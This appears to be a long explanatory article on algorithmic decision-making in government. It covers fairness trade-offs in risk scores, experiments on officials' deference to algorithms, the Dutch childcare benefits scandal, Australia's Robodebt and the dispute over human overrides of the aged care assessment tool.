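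The smaller gap isn't necessarily fairer. The 30% share gives about 140 places to single adults, so some families who would have had a home under strict ranking don't get one. Moon and Guha chose the weights arbitrarily, and their model covers a single round of allocation, whereas real agencies combine several rules and leave some discretion to staff. Still, the example shows that the city would have to choose between these groups even if it measured need more accurately.

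Scarcity makes the relative gap between groups more sensitive to the budget. In another of Moon and Guha's examples, 40% of one group and 1% of another receive help, so members of the first group are 40 times as likely to get it. If a small budget increase adds one percentage point to each rate, the ratio falls to about 20, although the absolute gap is still 39 points. A lottery would give everyone the same chance, but Moon and Guha note that this may be unacceptable when some people's needs are far more urgent than others'.

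### Which kind of impartiality is possible

A tool can apply the same rule to everyone, and an outsider who has the code can check that it does. But the rule itself, such as Cnaf's €600 target, may burden some people much more than others.

A tool can have equal false positive and false negative rates across groups. But when base rates differ and predictions are imperfect, its flags can't also be equally reliable for every group, and equalising the error rates may require a different threshold for each one. An agency that only calls its score "unbiased" hasn't said which of these properties the score lacks.

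No risk-scoring tool can be free of value choices, because somebody has to choose which outcome it predicts and the threshold for calling a person high risk. Chouldechova cites estimates that failing to flag a reoffender is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as flagging someone who would not reoffend. If the threshold is set to minimize expected harm, it would be about 28% at a ratio of 2.6 and about 6% at a ratio of 15. A defendant with a 20% chance of reoffending would therefore be low risk under the first estimate and high risk under the second.

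## Deference among Dutch officials: three experiments and the childcare benefits scandal

Once somebody has set a threshold for a risk score, the harm it does depends largely on how officials treat the people it flags. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, describe three experiments on this question with Dutch citizens and civil servants. They found no general tendency to trust algorithms more than human experts. They ran the third experiment a few weeks after the Dutch government resigned over its treatment of parents whom the tax authority had wrongly accused of childcare benefit fraud. That scandal involved a risk score, and people often cite it as a case of officials trusting a computer too much.

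### Choosing which teacher to dismiss

Participants imagined that they sat on the board of a secondary school. The school had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two, so each participant had to choose one to let go. A table gave a personnel officer's short written assessment of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted how well she would perform. Some participants, chosen at random, read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and the rest read that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate.

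The score and the written assessment always conflicted. The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, never had the worst written assessment, and in some versions she had the best. Anyone who let her go was therefore following the score despite the written assessment. If people did this more often when the score came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, that would be automation bias. Earlier experiments with American risk scores had compared people who saw a score with people who saw none, so they couldn't show whether an algorithm's score had more influence than an expert's.

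The task resembles the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher whose employer dismissed her over an algorithmic score despite her good record. It also suits ordinary citizens, because parents and other volunteers can sit on Dutch school boards. The table below shows the share of participants who followed the score.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Participants | 605 citizens | 904 citizens | 1,345 civil servants |
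| Date | February 2020 | March 2020 | February 2021 |
| Score came from an algorithm | 11.5% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Score came from human experts | 11.9% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Lowest-scoring teacher had a Dutch surname | – | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| Lowest-scoring teacher had a Moroccan surname | – | 12.3% | 5.0% |

When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc pooled the first two studies, 11.1% of citizens followed the score if it came from an algorithm and 10.5% if it came from human experts. The odds of following the score (the chance of following it divided by the chance of not following it) were 1.07 times as high with the algorithm, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.77 to 1.48. If 10.5% of people follow a human expert, the share who follow an algorithm could plausibly be from about 8% to 15%. A small automation bias is still possible in this task, but a large one is unlikely.

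The people who followed the score may not have made a mistake. Someone who believes that a score is 95% accurate might reasonably prefer it to a personnel officer's brief remarks, and the nine in ten who disregarded it may have dismissed the better teacher. The experiment tests whether the word "algorithm" makes a score more influential, which is a narrower question than whether officials follow bad advice.

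The result also conflicts with a large body of research showing that pilots and medical staff tend to rely too much on automated systems. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that those people trust automation because they use reliable systems every day, whereas only 21% of the citizens in the algorithm groups knew that public bodies used algorithms. They warn that officials may defer more as they get used to good tools, which an experiment with a single decision about imaginary teachers can't test.

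### The effect of a Moroccan surname

The second study also looked for selective adherence. For about half of the participants, the lowest-scoring teacher had the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, who often face negative stereotypes. The other two teachers kept typical Dutch names. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc analysed only the 792 participants of Dutch descent and found that 12.3% followed the score when it counted against El Amrani, compared with 8.6% when it counted against a teacher with a Dutch surname, an odds ratio of 1.5.

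This is the only one of the three studies that found selective adherence, and the evidence is weak. If 14 fewer of the 383 people who saw the Moroccan name had followed the score, there would have been no difference. The p-value was 0.042 on a one-sided test, in this case a test only for whether the name made people harsher. The researchers had registered that prediction in advance, so the test was legitimate, but a two-sided test gave 0.083, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The effect also lost statistical significance when they removed participants who hadn't read the task properly, although that made the sample smaller.

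The raw figures give even less support to the idea that people follow *algorithms* selectively. With human advice, the Moroccan surname raised the share who followed the score from 6.2% to 12.9%. With algorithmic advice, it rose only from 10.6% to 11.6%. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had predicted that an algorithm would make the bias worse. The gap between the two increases could easily be due to chance, and they acknowledge that the study had too few participants to test it well. They conclude that replacing a human adviser with an algorithm doesn't remove the bias, but these figures are also compatible with the algorithm removing most of it.

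The design is also a problem, because only the lowest-scoring teacher ever had a Moroccan surname, and participants who dismissed her may have been prejudiced against her whatever her score. To find out whether prejudice affected how they used the advice, the researchers would have needed a version in which El Amrani scored 8. The two explanations call for different remedies, since hiding the score wouldn't help a teacher whom the board wanted to dismiss anyway.

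Other studies make selective adherence more plausible. In two experiments from 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked members of the public to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Participants followed a risk score more closely when it rated a black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk, and judges in Kentucky have shown a similar pattern. Evidence on general deference is more mixed. In a 2022 study by Ryan Kennedy and colleagues, people trusted algorithmic risk assessments more than those of human experts, even after reading that the algorithms did no better than laypeople.

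### Civil servants after the scandal

For the third study, a government-owned research programme invited 3,294 civil servants from its online panel, and 41% took part. They worked in ministries, municipalities, the police and other public bodies. Compared with the civil service as a whole, they were older and more likely to be male.

These officials were less likely to follow the score when it came from an algorithm (4.8%) than when it came from human experts (8.6%). They were also less likely to follow it when the teacher had a Moroccan surname, whether it came from an algorithm or from experts. Both differences were statistically significant and the opposite of what the researchers had originally predicted.

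Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal changed how officials behaved. A third of the participants mentioned it when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms, and many criticised it unprompted. Among the 498 who hadn't known that public bodies used algorithms, the shares who followed the algorithm (6.9%) and the experts (8.8%) did not differ significantly. This fits their explanation, although participants who did know may also have differed from the others in ways unrelated to the scandal. Because the check compares algorithmic with human advice, it can't explain why officials were more lenient towards El Amrani.

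The officials may have been lenient because they wanted to look unprejudiced. The survey promised anonymity, but the invitation came from a panel linked to their employer, a month after ministers had resigned over discrimination. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc accept that this is plausible. They give less weight to the possibility that professional training protects officials from bias, because other research has found discrimination among trained civil servants.

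Apart from its timing, the third study also differed from the second in that its participants were officials instead of citizens and, for technical reasons, all saw the version in which the lowest-scoring teacher had the best written assessment. Without a group of civil servants who did the same task before the scandal, nobody can tell how much of the change the scandal caused, or whether the change lasted.

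### What the tax authority's model scored

Dutch childcare benefit covers part of what parents pay for registered childcare. About 583,000 households received it, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, which investigated the scandal. Toeslagen, the tax authority's benefits division, paid it and reclaimed overpayments.

From April 2013 to November 2019, Toeslagen used a risk model to choose which new or changed claims for childcare and rent benefit its staff should check. A letter to parliament, Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), explains how it worked. Every month, before payments went out, the model gave each claim a score from 0 to 1 for the risk that it contained an error. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% of claims scored below 0.2. Staff checked the claims with the highest scores, and the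 number they checked depended on how many people were available. The finance ministry says that this kept delays short. It also meant that a claim with the same score could be checked in one month but not in another, depending on staffing.

Staff trained the model on claims they had found to be correct or incorrect. At first these came mostly from earlier manual checks. Later they included claims the model had selected, which could have reinforced its mistakes, and some staff had picked at random, which would have helped to correct them. For childcare benefit, the model used income, benefit debts, the number of children, whether the parent was single, and the distance between home and the childcare provider. Families who paid only a small share of the cost often got higher scores, because staff had found more errors in their claims.

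One indicator recorded whether the claimant was Dutch, and a "no" raised the risk score. Officials included it partly because a benefits fraud involving Bulgarians came to light around the time they were building the model, and partly because they had the impression that foreigners found the forms difficult and made more mistakes. In 2013 the deputy national ombudsman warned that such rules could discriminate in practice even if nobody had designed them to. As the model received more correct claims from foreigners, nationality predicted errors less well, and Toeslagen removed the indicator for childcare benefit in October 2018 and for rent benefit after April 2019.

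The data protection authority ruled that using nationality in this way was unlawful and discriminatory, since Toeslagen could have used less intrusive methods. In 2021 it fined the finance minister €2.75 million for this and for the handling of dual-nationality records. Computable, a Dutch technology magazine, reported that the tax authority should have deleted those records in January 2014 but kept and used them.

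The model's nationality indicator counted anyone with a Dutch passport as Dutch, even if they also had another passport. It therefore can't explain why families with dual nationality suffered, though accounts of the scandal often say they made up most of the victims. Other indicators may have raised their scores. The data protection authority also found discrimination in investigations by individual officials, for which the model's designers weren't to blame.

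### What staff saw about a flagged family

The officials who checked the selected claims saw neither the risk score nor the reason for selection, according to the Ministerie van Financiën. They compared each claim with the legal requirements and asked for documents if something seemed wrong. New claimants might wait one to several months for their first payment. Existing claimants kept their benefit during the check but didn't receive any increase they had requested. Staff could wrongly cut the benefit if a parent failed to send a document, or if Toeslagen received it but didn't file it properly.

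These case handlers couldn't defer to a score they hadn't seen, so they don't fit very well with Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's description of the scandal as a "textbook example" of biased algorithms meeting biased officials. They did know that the claim had been selected for a check, and may have treated that as grounds for suspicion. But without a comparison with families picked by a colleague, the scandal isn't evidence that selection by a computer made officials more suspicious.

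Some other officials did see the scores. In April 2022, Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022) corrected what the finance ministry had told parliament four months earlier. A team that screened reports of abuse had received the scores and could pass them on to fraud investigators. Toeslagen had also used them to select addresses for joint inspections with other agencies, and in an inquiry connected with terrorist financing. The ministry ordered an outside investigation into how far the scores had spread and what the consequences were. Officials in these teams could most easily have deferred to the model, because they were looking for crime and had scores designed to catch errors in claims.

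### Harsh law and political pressure

A check could ruin a family because of how Toeslagen applied the law. Until the end of 2019, staff could stop childcare benefit and reclaim it if some information was missing or a parent had failed to pay a small part of their own share of the cost. For example, a family might have received €12,000 towards a €13,000 childcare bill and been able to prove that it paid €800 of its own €1,000 share. Officials could then demand the full €12,000, whereas a proportionate rule might have cost the family a few hundred euros. Some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and bankruptcies and family breakdowns followed.

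Politicians had also pushed for a hard line on fraud. From 2013, with the Bulgarian case still recent, Toeslagen concentrated on preventing improper claims. It put more effort into helping people avoid mistakes only from 2016. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee's report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, concluded that the handling of childcare benefit had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed the legislature and the courts as well as Toeslagen. The government resigned the following month.

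The model mainly affected which families officials checked. Between 2014 and 2019 they checked about 79,000 people it had selected, and single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented among them. Part of this was to be expected, since poorer families receive larger benefits, but the ministry accepts that bias may also have played a role. Choosing the same number of claims at random would have spread the burden more evenly, but a family with a small error could still have lost its entire benefit. If Toeslagen had kept the model and applied a proportionate rule, poor and foreign parents would still have faced more checks and delays, but far fewer would have been ruined.

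The criteria for compensation support this division. To decide whether officials had been biased against a parent, the government looks for five kinds of conduct, which the state secretary responsible, Sandra Palmen, listed in Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026):

- stopping the benefit without assessing the individual case
- demanding too many documents
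- carrying out a "zero tolerance" investigation
- failing to ask for information that was missing
- refusing or reducing the benefit over the slightest irregularity

An official could do all of these without a risk score.

The teacher experiments left out most of the pressures on the people who handled these claims. Participants saw the contrary evidence in the same table as the score and could act on it without any further work. A Toeslagen official who suspected that a parent was honest would have had to request documents, wait for them and make sure that someone filed them, while the strict application of the law made it easy to stop the payment. Random assignment lets researchers isolate how people respond to a piece of advice, but it doesn't measure how often officials in a real agency have the time, information or authority to reject it. The scandal is better evidence about that, but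 it is poor evidence about automation bias because officials who had never trusted a computer could have done the same harm.

### Victims and compensation in 2026

By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for compensation and the government had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). Each victim is entitled to at least €30,000, and the average award was about €40,400. The numbers of applicants and victims can't be compared directly with the 79,000 people whose claims the model selected. That total includes people who claimed rent benefit and people who passed the check unharmed, and a parent could become a victim without the model selecting her claim.

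About 14,740 of the recognised victims, or a third, had not qualified at a quicker first check. Assessors recognised them only after a fuller review, which gave parents more opportunity to tell their own story. This might mean that listening to people uncovers injustices that the records don't show, or that the reviews were too generous.

The newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that the government had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, and that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings. Its seven sources had worked closely on the assessments, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). If the report is right, there may be fewer than 24,000 genuine victims. Palmen rejected it as incorrect and incomplete. Part of the dispute concerns parents whose benefit Toeslagen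 stopped because they supposedly never answered its letters. Palmen pointed out that postal records show only that Toeslagen sent a standard letter, not whether or how the parent replied. Only reassessing every case could settle the number, and she has ruled that out because it would be impractical and would alarm parents who had been promised they could keep the money.

Compensation for further losses, such as lost income or a home that a family had to sell, is far from complete. Parents had submitted more than 20,000 claims by June 2026, and the government expects about 26,000 and wants to finish by the end of 2027. It emerged in September that a promised review of every case in which the authorities had removed a victim's children from home would not go ahead for now, according to EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026). A court in The Hague has since held the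 state liable for harm to the children of one victim, according to a parliamentary question by van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026).

Parents can claim further losses through a government website, where they can get an offer within a month, or through a foundation called SGH, which listens to their story and takes about three times as long. Both routes use the same principles to calculate the damage. The ministry had hoped that more parents would choose the faster one, but four out of five have chosen SGH. SGH completes around 300 claims a month and needs to complete at least 675 to meet the government's target, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026).

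## Australia: Robodebt and the aged care assessment tool

Two Australian programmes gave staff less discretion than Dutch benefits staff had, who could at least ask for more documents if they thought a parent was probably honest. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government reclaimed welfare payments through a scheme popularly known as Robodebt, and it demanded money from many people without staff examining their cases. An aged care assessment tool has set funding for help at home since November 2025. A trained assessor examines every case but can't change the tool's result.

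### Robodebt

Australians on unemployment or student benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, and the law tied each fortnight's payment to that fortnight's income. The tax office had only annual figures from employers. Robodebt compared the two. If the records didn't match and the person couldn't explain why, the program spread the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights of the year.

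Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A woman works for the first half of the year at $2,000 a fortnight and claims nothing. She then loses her job and correctly receives $500 in each of the other 13 fortnights. Her employer tells the tax office that she earned $26,000.

- Spread over 26 fortnights, $26,000 is $1,000 a fortnight.
- On that income her benefit would have been $500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $50.
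- The program concludes that she received $450 too much in each of 13 fortnights, and so owes $5,850.

She owes nothing. Averaging is reliable only for people with steady earnings, and people who go on and off benefits are among the least likely to have them.

Before Robodebt, staff investigated each mismatch and could ask the employer for payroll records. They did about 20,000 of these checks a year, but by late 2016 the automated system was sending about 20,000 letters a week. People who received a letter had to explain the mismatch themselves, which could mean finding payslips from a job they had left years before. If they didn't reply, the system kept the averaged figure. In practice people had to disprove the debt, although the law put the burden of proof on the government.

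In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that raising debts by averaging might not comply with the legislation. In 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz gave the department draft advice that the practice was unlawful, and the department did not have it finalised. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, days before it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato was invalid.

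The judge who approved a class action settlement in 2021 put the unlawful debts at $1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about $751 million of this, and agreed to refund it and pay $112 million in compensation. In 2025 it agreed to pay another $475 million. Some of the harm was harder to reverse. People also complained to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies, about missing records, slow reassessments and bankruptcy, according to a passage from the Ombudsman's report on the law blog barnoldlaw (2021).

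Catherine Holmes, the judge who led a Royal Commission into Robodebt, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in her July 2023 report. She found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to cabinet and later became prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled about whether the scheme needed new legislation. Morrison rejects that finding.

The computer divided correctly, so better software would not have helped. Robodebt is also not good evidence of automation bias, because the government had removed the step where staff would have looked at the result. Some senior officials knew of the legal advice, so misplaced faith in a machine can't be the whole explanation.

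Two of the Commission's recommendations bear directly on the aged care tool. The first said that people affected by automated decisions should have a plain-language explanation and a clear way to seek review, and that agencies should publish their rules and algorithms so that experts can examine them. The second said that the government should set up a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

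### How the aged care tool sets a funding level

Support at Home, which began on 1 November 2025 under a new Aged Care Act, pays for services such as physiotherapy that help older people stay in their homes. The Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) determines how much each person gets. The steps below draw on The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, which describes a Senate hearing in early 2026, and on the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Dot points on override* (2026), internal papers released under freedom of information law.

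1. An assessor visits or telephones the older person. About 24% of assessments take place by phone, and a complex one can last three hours.
2. The assessor enters answers to fixed questions, including results from one or more of 11 clinical tests.
3. An algorithm considers what the person is able to do, how well their needs are already being met, and "compounding factors" that make their case more complex than similar ones.
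4. The algorithm assigns one of eight funding levels, or finds the person ineligible for ongoing help. A separate algorithm decides their priority.
5. An official called the assessment delegate checks that the assessor has filled in the tool properly and issues the decision.

Assessors can also type notes in their own words, but the algorithm doesn't use them. If an assessor writes that a man's daughter, who does all his shopping, is moving away next month, the note can shape his support plan, which says what help he should get. Her move affects the money available for that help only if a fixed question also captures it. Officials told the hearing that the notes were "not in any sense meaningless" because of their role in the plan. David Pocock, an independent senator, asked how important the notes could be if they didn't affect the level of care or priority.

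The clinical tests are another source of error. According to Aged Care Insite's *New aged care algorithm under investigation by ombudsman*, the error rates of the 11 tests compound when assessors use them together. If each test were right 95% of the time and their errors were independent, all 11 would be right for only 57% of people, though this overstates the problem because many people don't need every test and a small mistake may not change someone's funding level. Still, an algorithm that treats the same answers alike can give two similar people different levels if one is tested on a bad day.

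The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the algorithm as rules-based. In October 2025 a departmental official explained in an email that the Aged Care Rules, which tied assessors to the algorithm's result, set out the first two layers of the calculation but not the third. That layer, the compounding factors, consists of regression equations that weight each factor using data from past assessments. The official thought that outside experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model", but they would need the missing equations to do so.

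### The department's reasons

Under the previous system, assessors had considerable discretion. Greg Pugh, a senior official in the department, told the senators that people with similar clinical needs often received "vastly different outcomes" depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved about 20–25% of home care packages at the highest of the four levels then in use, but in some jurisdictions the share reached 60%. Pugh also said some people received more than they needed, and pointed to $4 billion in unspent package funds.

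This is the consistency argument for algorithms, applied to a service with a limited budget. If one assessor gives a generous package to someone with modest needs, another person may have to wait longer. The regional gap is large, and differences in people's health probably don't explain all of it. But these totals don't show how much is due to the assessors, because some regions may have frailer residents. To measure the assessors' effect, the department would have to give several of them the same case, as researchers have done with judges. The unspent money is weaker evidence, since people may also leave a package unspent because they can't find a provider with available staff.

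Sam Rae, the aged care minister, has also defended the tool by citing shorter waits. In October 2026 he said that the median wait for an assessment was under a month, down from as long as ten months under the old system, according to The Weekly Times' *Minister defends algorithm as watchdog finds unfair outcomes* (2026). That compares the median wait now with the longest waits before. The audit office put the average wait outside hospitals at 53.5 days in October 2025, just before the change, with about 113,150 people waiting. Waits may well have fallen substantially, but it isn't clear why banning overrides would have shortened them, because people wait for an assessor to become available and an override comes after the assessment.

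A department could use a single tool to make decisions more consistent and still let assessors depart from it with written reasons. Pocock asked what the point of the delegates was if they couldn't depart from the tool. Julia Atkinson, another official, replied that they checked whether assessors had used it properly. She said that "the decision taken by the assessor is to run the algorithm" and that the algorithm's outcome was not the assessor's decision.

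That is hard to reconcile with the department's October 2025 briefing, which said that delegates "decide on the classification levels". Critics who want a person to answer for each decision would object whether or not delegates do decide. If they do, a delegate asked to justify an older person's level may have no honest answer except that the tool produced it. Otherwise, no official has decided how much help that person should get.

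### Who removed the override

In a small trial in 2022, assessors who used the tool on actors playing older people could override it. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that the department's early guidance also promised an override. The Medical Republic reports that the decision to remove the override came in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, but the official remarks it quotes link that budget only to the choice of an algorithm. When senators asked who had removed the override, Pugh said the decision was "made by government", without naming anyone.

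The department's files show that the details reached assessors late. Officials settled a set of points on the override on 14 October 2025. They then planned to publish a revised manual on 31 October, the day before the new system began, and to telephone the assessment organisations. According to their script, assessors had to accept the tool's result when recommending ongoing home support, but could override it to recommend residential care or certain short-term services, such as end-of-life care. If asked whether assessors could override the result for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, officials were to say no, but encourage assessors to use culturally appropriate tests.

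The department argued that the law left no room for a different funding level, because section 78 of the Act requires delegates to follow the criteria in the rules when they set a level, and section 81-10 of the rules defines who qualifies for each one. Scarr (2026), in *Senate Speech*, objected that section 81-10 does not mention overrides. He is a senator on the committee that scrutinises such rules, and he said nobody had suggested to it that guidelines would forbid overrides. Both accounts can be right, because a rule that fixes exactly who gets what leaves an assessor nothing to decide, even if it never mentions overrides, and legislators can easily miss that consequence.

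An outside review had been more cautious about removing people from the decision. In 2023 the department used the tool's questions in a three-month trial and collected 22,002 assessments. Taylor Fry, the consulting firm that reviewed the data, said it would be prudent to run such a system for a period before it directly affected funding. The firm's remit did not include judging whether the system performed well enough to replace a human decision-maker. Fewer than 3% of the people in the trial took the incontinence and depression tests, probably because most didn't meet the criteria for them, and few took the memory tests in the first half of the trial.

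The department has often cited this trial, while critics say that nobody trialled the algorithm before it took effect. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because the trial collected answers to build and refine a classification system. It did not let the finished algorithm decide people's funding and then check whether the levels were right.

### Deference by law and deference by habit

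Suppose an assessor thinks that a woman needs level 5, but the tool gives her level 3 and the assessor accepts it. The assessor is obeying the law rather than showing automation bias, and obeying it doesn't show whether the assessor trusts the tool. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reports that assessors were among the people who had made hundreds of complaints about the tool by April 2026.

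The department could also enforce compliance through its contracts with the assessment organisations, which run for five years and are worth $1.5 billion in total. The assessors' software still had an override function, because assessors needed it for residential and short-term care. The department planned to monitor how often they used it and to raise any improper use as part of managing the contracts, although it promised to be "supportive and educational" while people adjusted.

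Officials who defer to a computer by habit have the authority to check its decisions but don't do so. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) may describe an example. It concerns "Mr D", who complained about how the Department of Home Affairs handled visas for him and his family. The subtitle refers to agencies' need to be "willing to check automated decisions", which suggests that officials were reluctant to check rather than legally barred from doing so.

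Software can also take away discretion that the law grants. In 2022 Parliament gave officials more discretion over whether to cut off a job seeker's payment. Nobody updated the largely automated system that applied the penalties, and it wrongly stopped payments for over two years, according to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*.

These problems need different remedies. With training or more time, visa officers might check a result, and a programmer could have restored the missing step for job seekers. An aged care assessor already has a view of the case, but only a change in the law would let her act on it.

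According to Liao, Peter Willcocks, who sits on a panel that advises the government on aged care, has likened the tool to Robodebt. The comparison fits in that both leave the person affected to find and challenge the mistake, but legally the two are almost opposites. Robodebt was unlawful because the government had no proper evidence of what people earned each fortnight. On the department's reading, the law prescribes whatever level the aged care algorithm produces, provided the assessor has answered every question correctly. A court might then have no error to correct, even if every clinician involved thought the level was too low. When the law requires deference to an algorithm, Parliament can at least see that requirement and vote to end it.

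### Complaints and reviews

Older people who disagree with their level have 28 days to ask the department for an internal review. The figures changed considerably during 2026.

| Reviews since 1 November 2025 | At the Senate hearing, early 2026 | By early June 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Requests | about 800 | 989 |
| Finalised | 181 | 606 |
| Decision changed | 24 | 132 |
| Changed, as a share of those finalised | 13% | 22% |

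The old system received 170 requests in the whole of 2024–25. If the 989 arrived over the seven months to early June, the monthly rate was about ten times as high. The increase is too large to dismiss, though some of it may reflect the start of a new programme.

The 22% figure makes the original decisions look more reliable than they may have been. Of the 606 finalised requests, people withdrew 215, and the department found that another 102 had no legal standing. It upheld 92 decisions and changed 132, so among the cases that Liao lists as upheld or changed, 59% changed. (The outcomes she gives add up to 541, which leaves 65 unexplained.)

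People who ask for a review are more likely than others to have been given the wrong level, so the 59% can't be taken as the tool's overall error rate. The 989 requests are a tiny share of the roughly half a million assessments Rae expected in the year. Most people may have been satisfied, or they may have been too ill to complain or unaware that they could. A changed decision also doesn't prove that the algorithm was at fault, because a reviewer might have corrected a wrong answer before running it again.

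Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, said it had more than 150 examples of incorrect results, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Providers see their clients regularly and may know their needs well, but they earn more when clients get larger packages.

The department attributed some mistakes to the people entering the data. Pugh told senators that the tool was "only as strong as the information entered into it". Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, said the department had "missed the point" by blaming assessors, as reported in The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. Officials who follow a tool are usually protected from blame, but these assessors could be held responsible for mistakes even though they were required to use its results.

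The government made two changes in June 2026. On 3 June it announced one of them, a faster route for people with motor neurone disease, because the tool had repeatedly underestimated how urgently they needed help. The exception was sensible, but it did nothing for people with other illnesses that get worse just as quickly.

The second change let assessors correct mistakes in completed assessments, which the software had previously locked. From 29 June, delegates could send an assessment back and compare the old result with the new one, according to The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. Kathy Eagar, a professor and prominent critic of the tool, called this a "potential workaround" that would create extra inefficiencies. The change helps if an assessor forgot to record a fall. But if she recorded everything correctly and the algorithm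 gave the fall too little weight, she has nothing to correct and might be tempted to exaggerate another answer to get the level she thinks is right. The department would then lose the reliable data it needs to improve the algorithm.

### The Ombudsman's report

The Commonwealth Ombudsman announced an investigation in April 2026. The national commissioners for human rights and age discrimination welcomed it and called for human oversight and accessible review, according to the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026).

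The Ombudsman's report came out on 26 October. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman found the department had administered the system unreasonably. The Ombudsman also confirmed, according to the article, that the law gave assessors no authority to replace the system's decisions, even when they judged a result clinically inappropriate. The Weekly Times reports that the department had introduced the tool without a meaningful risk assessment.

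The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with the two Robodebt recommendations, one on explanation and review and the other on an independent auditor. The Ombudsman said that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box". A department official had denied this in almost the same words a year earlier. The official meant that an expert with the equations could follow them, while the Ombudsman was considering what the public could find out. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, less than three weeks before the report. The Ombudsman welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outsiders could use the information to reproduce a person's result.

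In its defence, the department cited the 22,000 trial assessments and more than 200,000 from 2024–25, which it had used to adjust the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the department had done this work on older versions of the tool, under the previous law.

As EconoTimes notes, the Ombudsman did not check whether the algorithm's results made clinical sense or measure how often they were wrong. The Ombudsman's report is therefore strong evidence that the department explained and supervised the tool badly, but much weaker evidence that the tool makes worse decisions than assessors did. Rae says the new system is fairer and more accurate than the old one, which the findings neither support nor refute. The department could best defend that claim by publishing a comparison of both systems on the same cases.

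The Ombudsman made ten recommendations. The most important was for a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The government accepted six, but not this one, which the department "noted". Rae argued that there had "always been human oversight", because a person carried out every assessment. That is true of gathering the information, but oversight normally also includes the power to change the outcome.

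### Override or escalation

On 2 July 2026, before the report, the Senate passed a bill that would let qualified assessors vary the tool's result, require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and give anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 a right to reassessment if they believe the algorithm's result was wrong. Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokeswoman on aged care, introduced the bill. *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (The Greens, 2026) says that the Greens, the Coalition and Pocock sponsored it together. Only the governing Labor Party opposed it, according to *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026).

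A bill also has to pass the House of Representatives, where the government has a majority. A Change.org petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, says the government is blocking it there.

According to Aged Care Insite, the bill would let assessors override the tool when it has underestimated someone's needs or priority. If assessors can only raise a level, some of the inconsistency Pugh complained about could return, and other people might wait longer because the budget is limited. The petition cites a finding by the television programme Four Corners that more than 4,800 people died in 2024–25 while waiting for care that assessors had already said they needed. Those deaths came before the ban on overriding, so they are evidence of a shortage of care, which an override wouldn't fix.

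The government prefers what it calls an escalation pathway, which Parliament approved in October and is due to start on 11 January 2027. If an assessor advises that the tool can't properly assess someone's complex condition, a delegate of the department can accept the advice and allow "an alternate clinically informed approach". Rae acknowledged that escalation and override are "importantly different". The Ombudsman's proposal would let a delegate act whenever a result was clinically inappropriate, while the government's requires the person to have an exceptional condition first. Someone with ordinary arthritis might therefore not qualify, even if their level is plainly too low. The Older Persons Advocacy Network called the pathway "a sensible approach" but wanted more detail, including on how people could appeal.

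In late November a Senate committee published an interim report on the tool. According to Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026), a short summary on a medical AI blog, the committee called for immediate legislation to let assessors override the algorithm. It also found that faulty scoring was delaying care and pushing people into hospitals and residential homes too early. If the committee is right, the tool may be moving costs to more expensive services instead of saving money. Testing this would require comparing people the tool placed at a low level with similar people who got more help. Yusuf Yesil, the doctor who wrote the summary, points out that an override would not fix the faults in the software.

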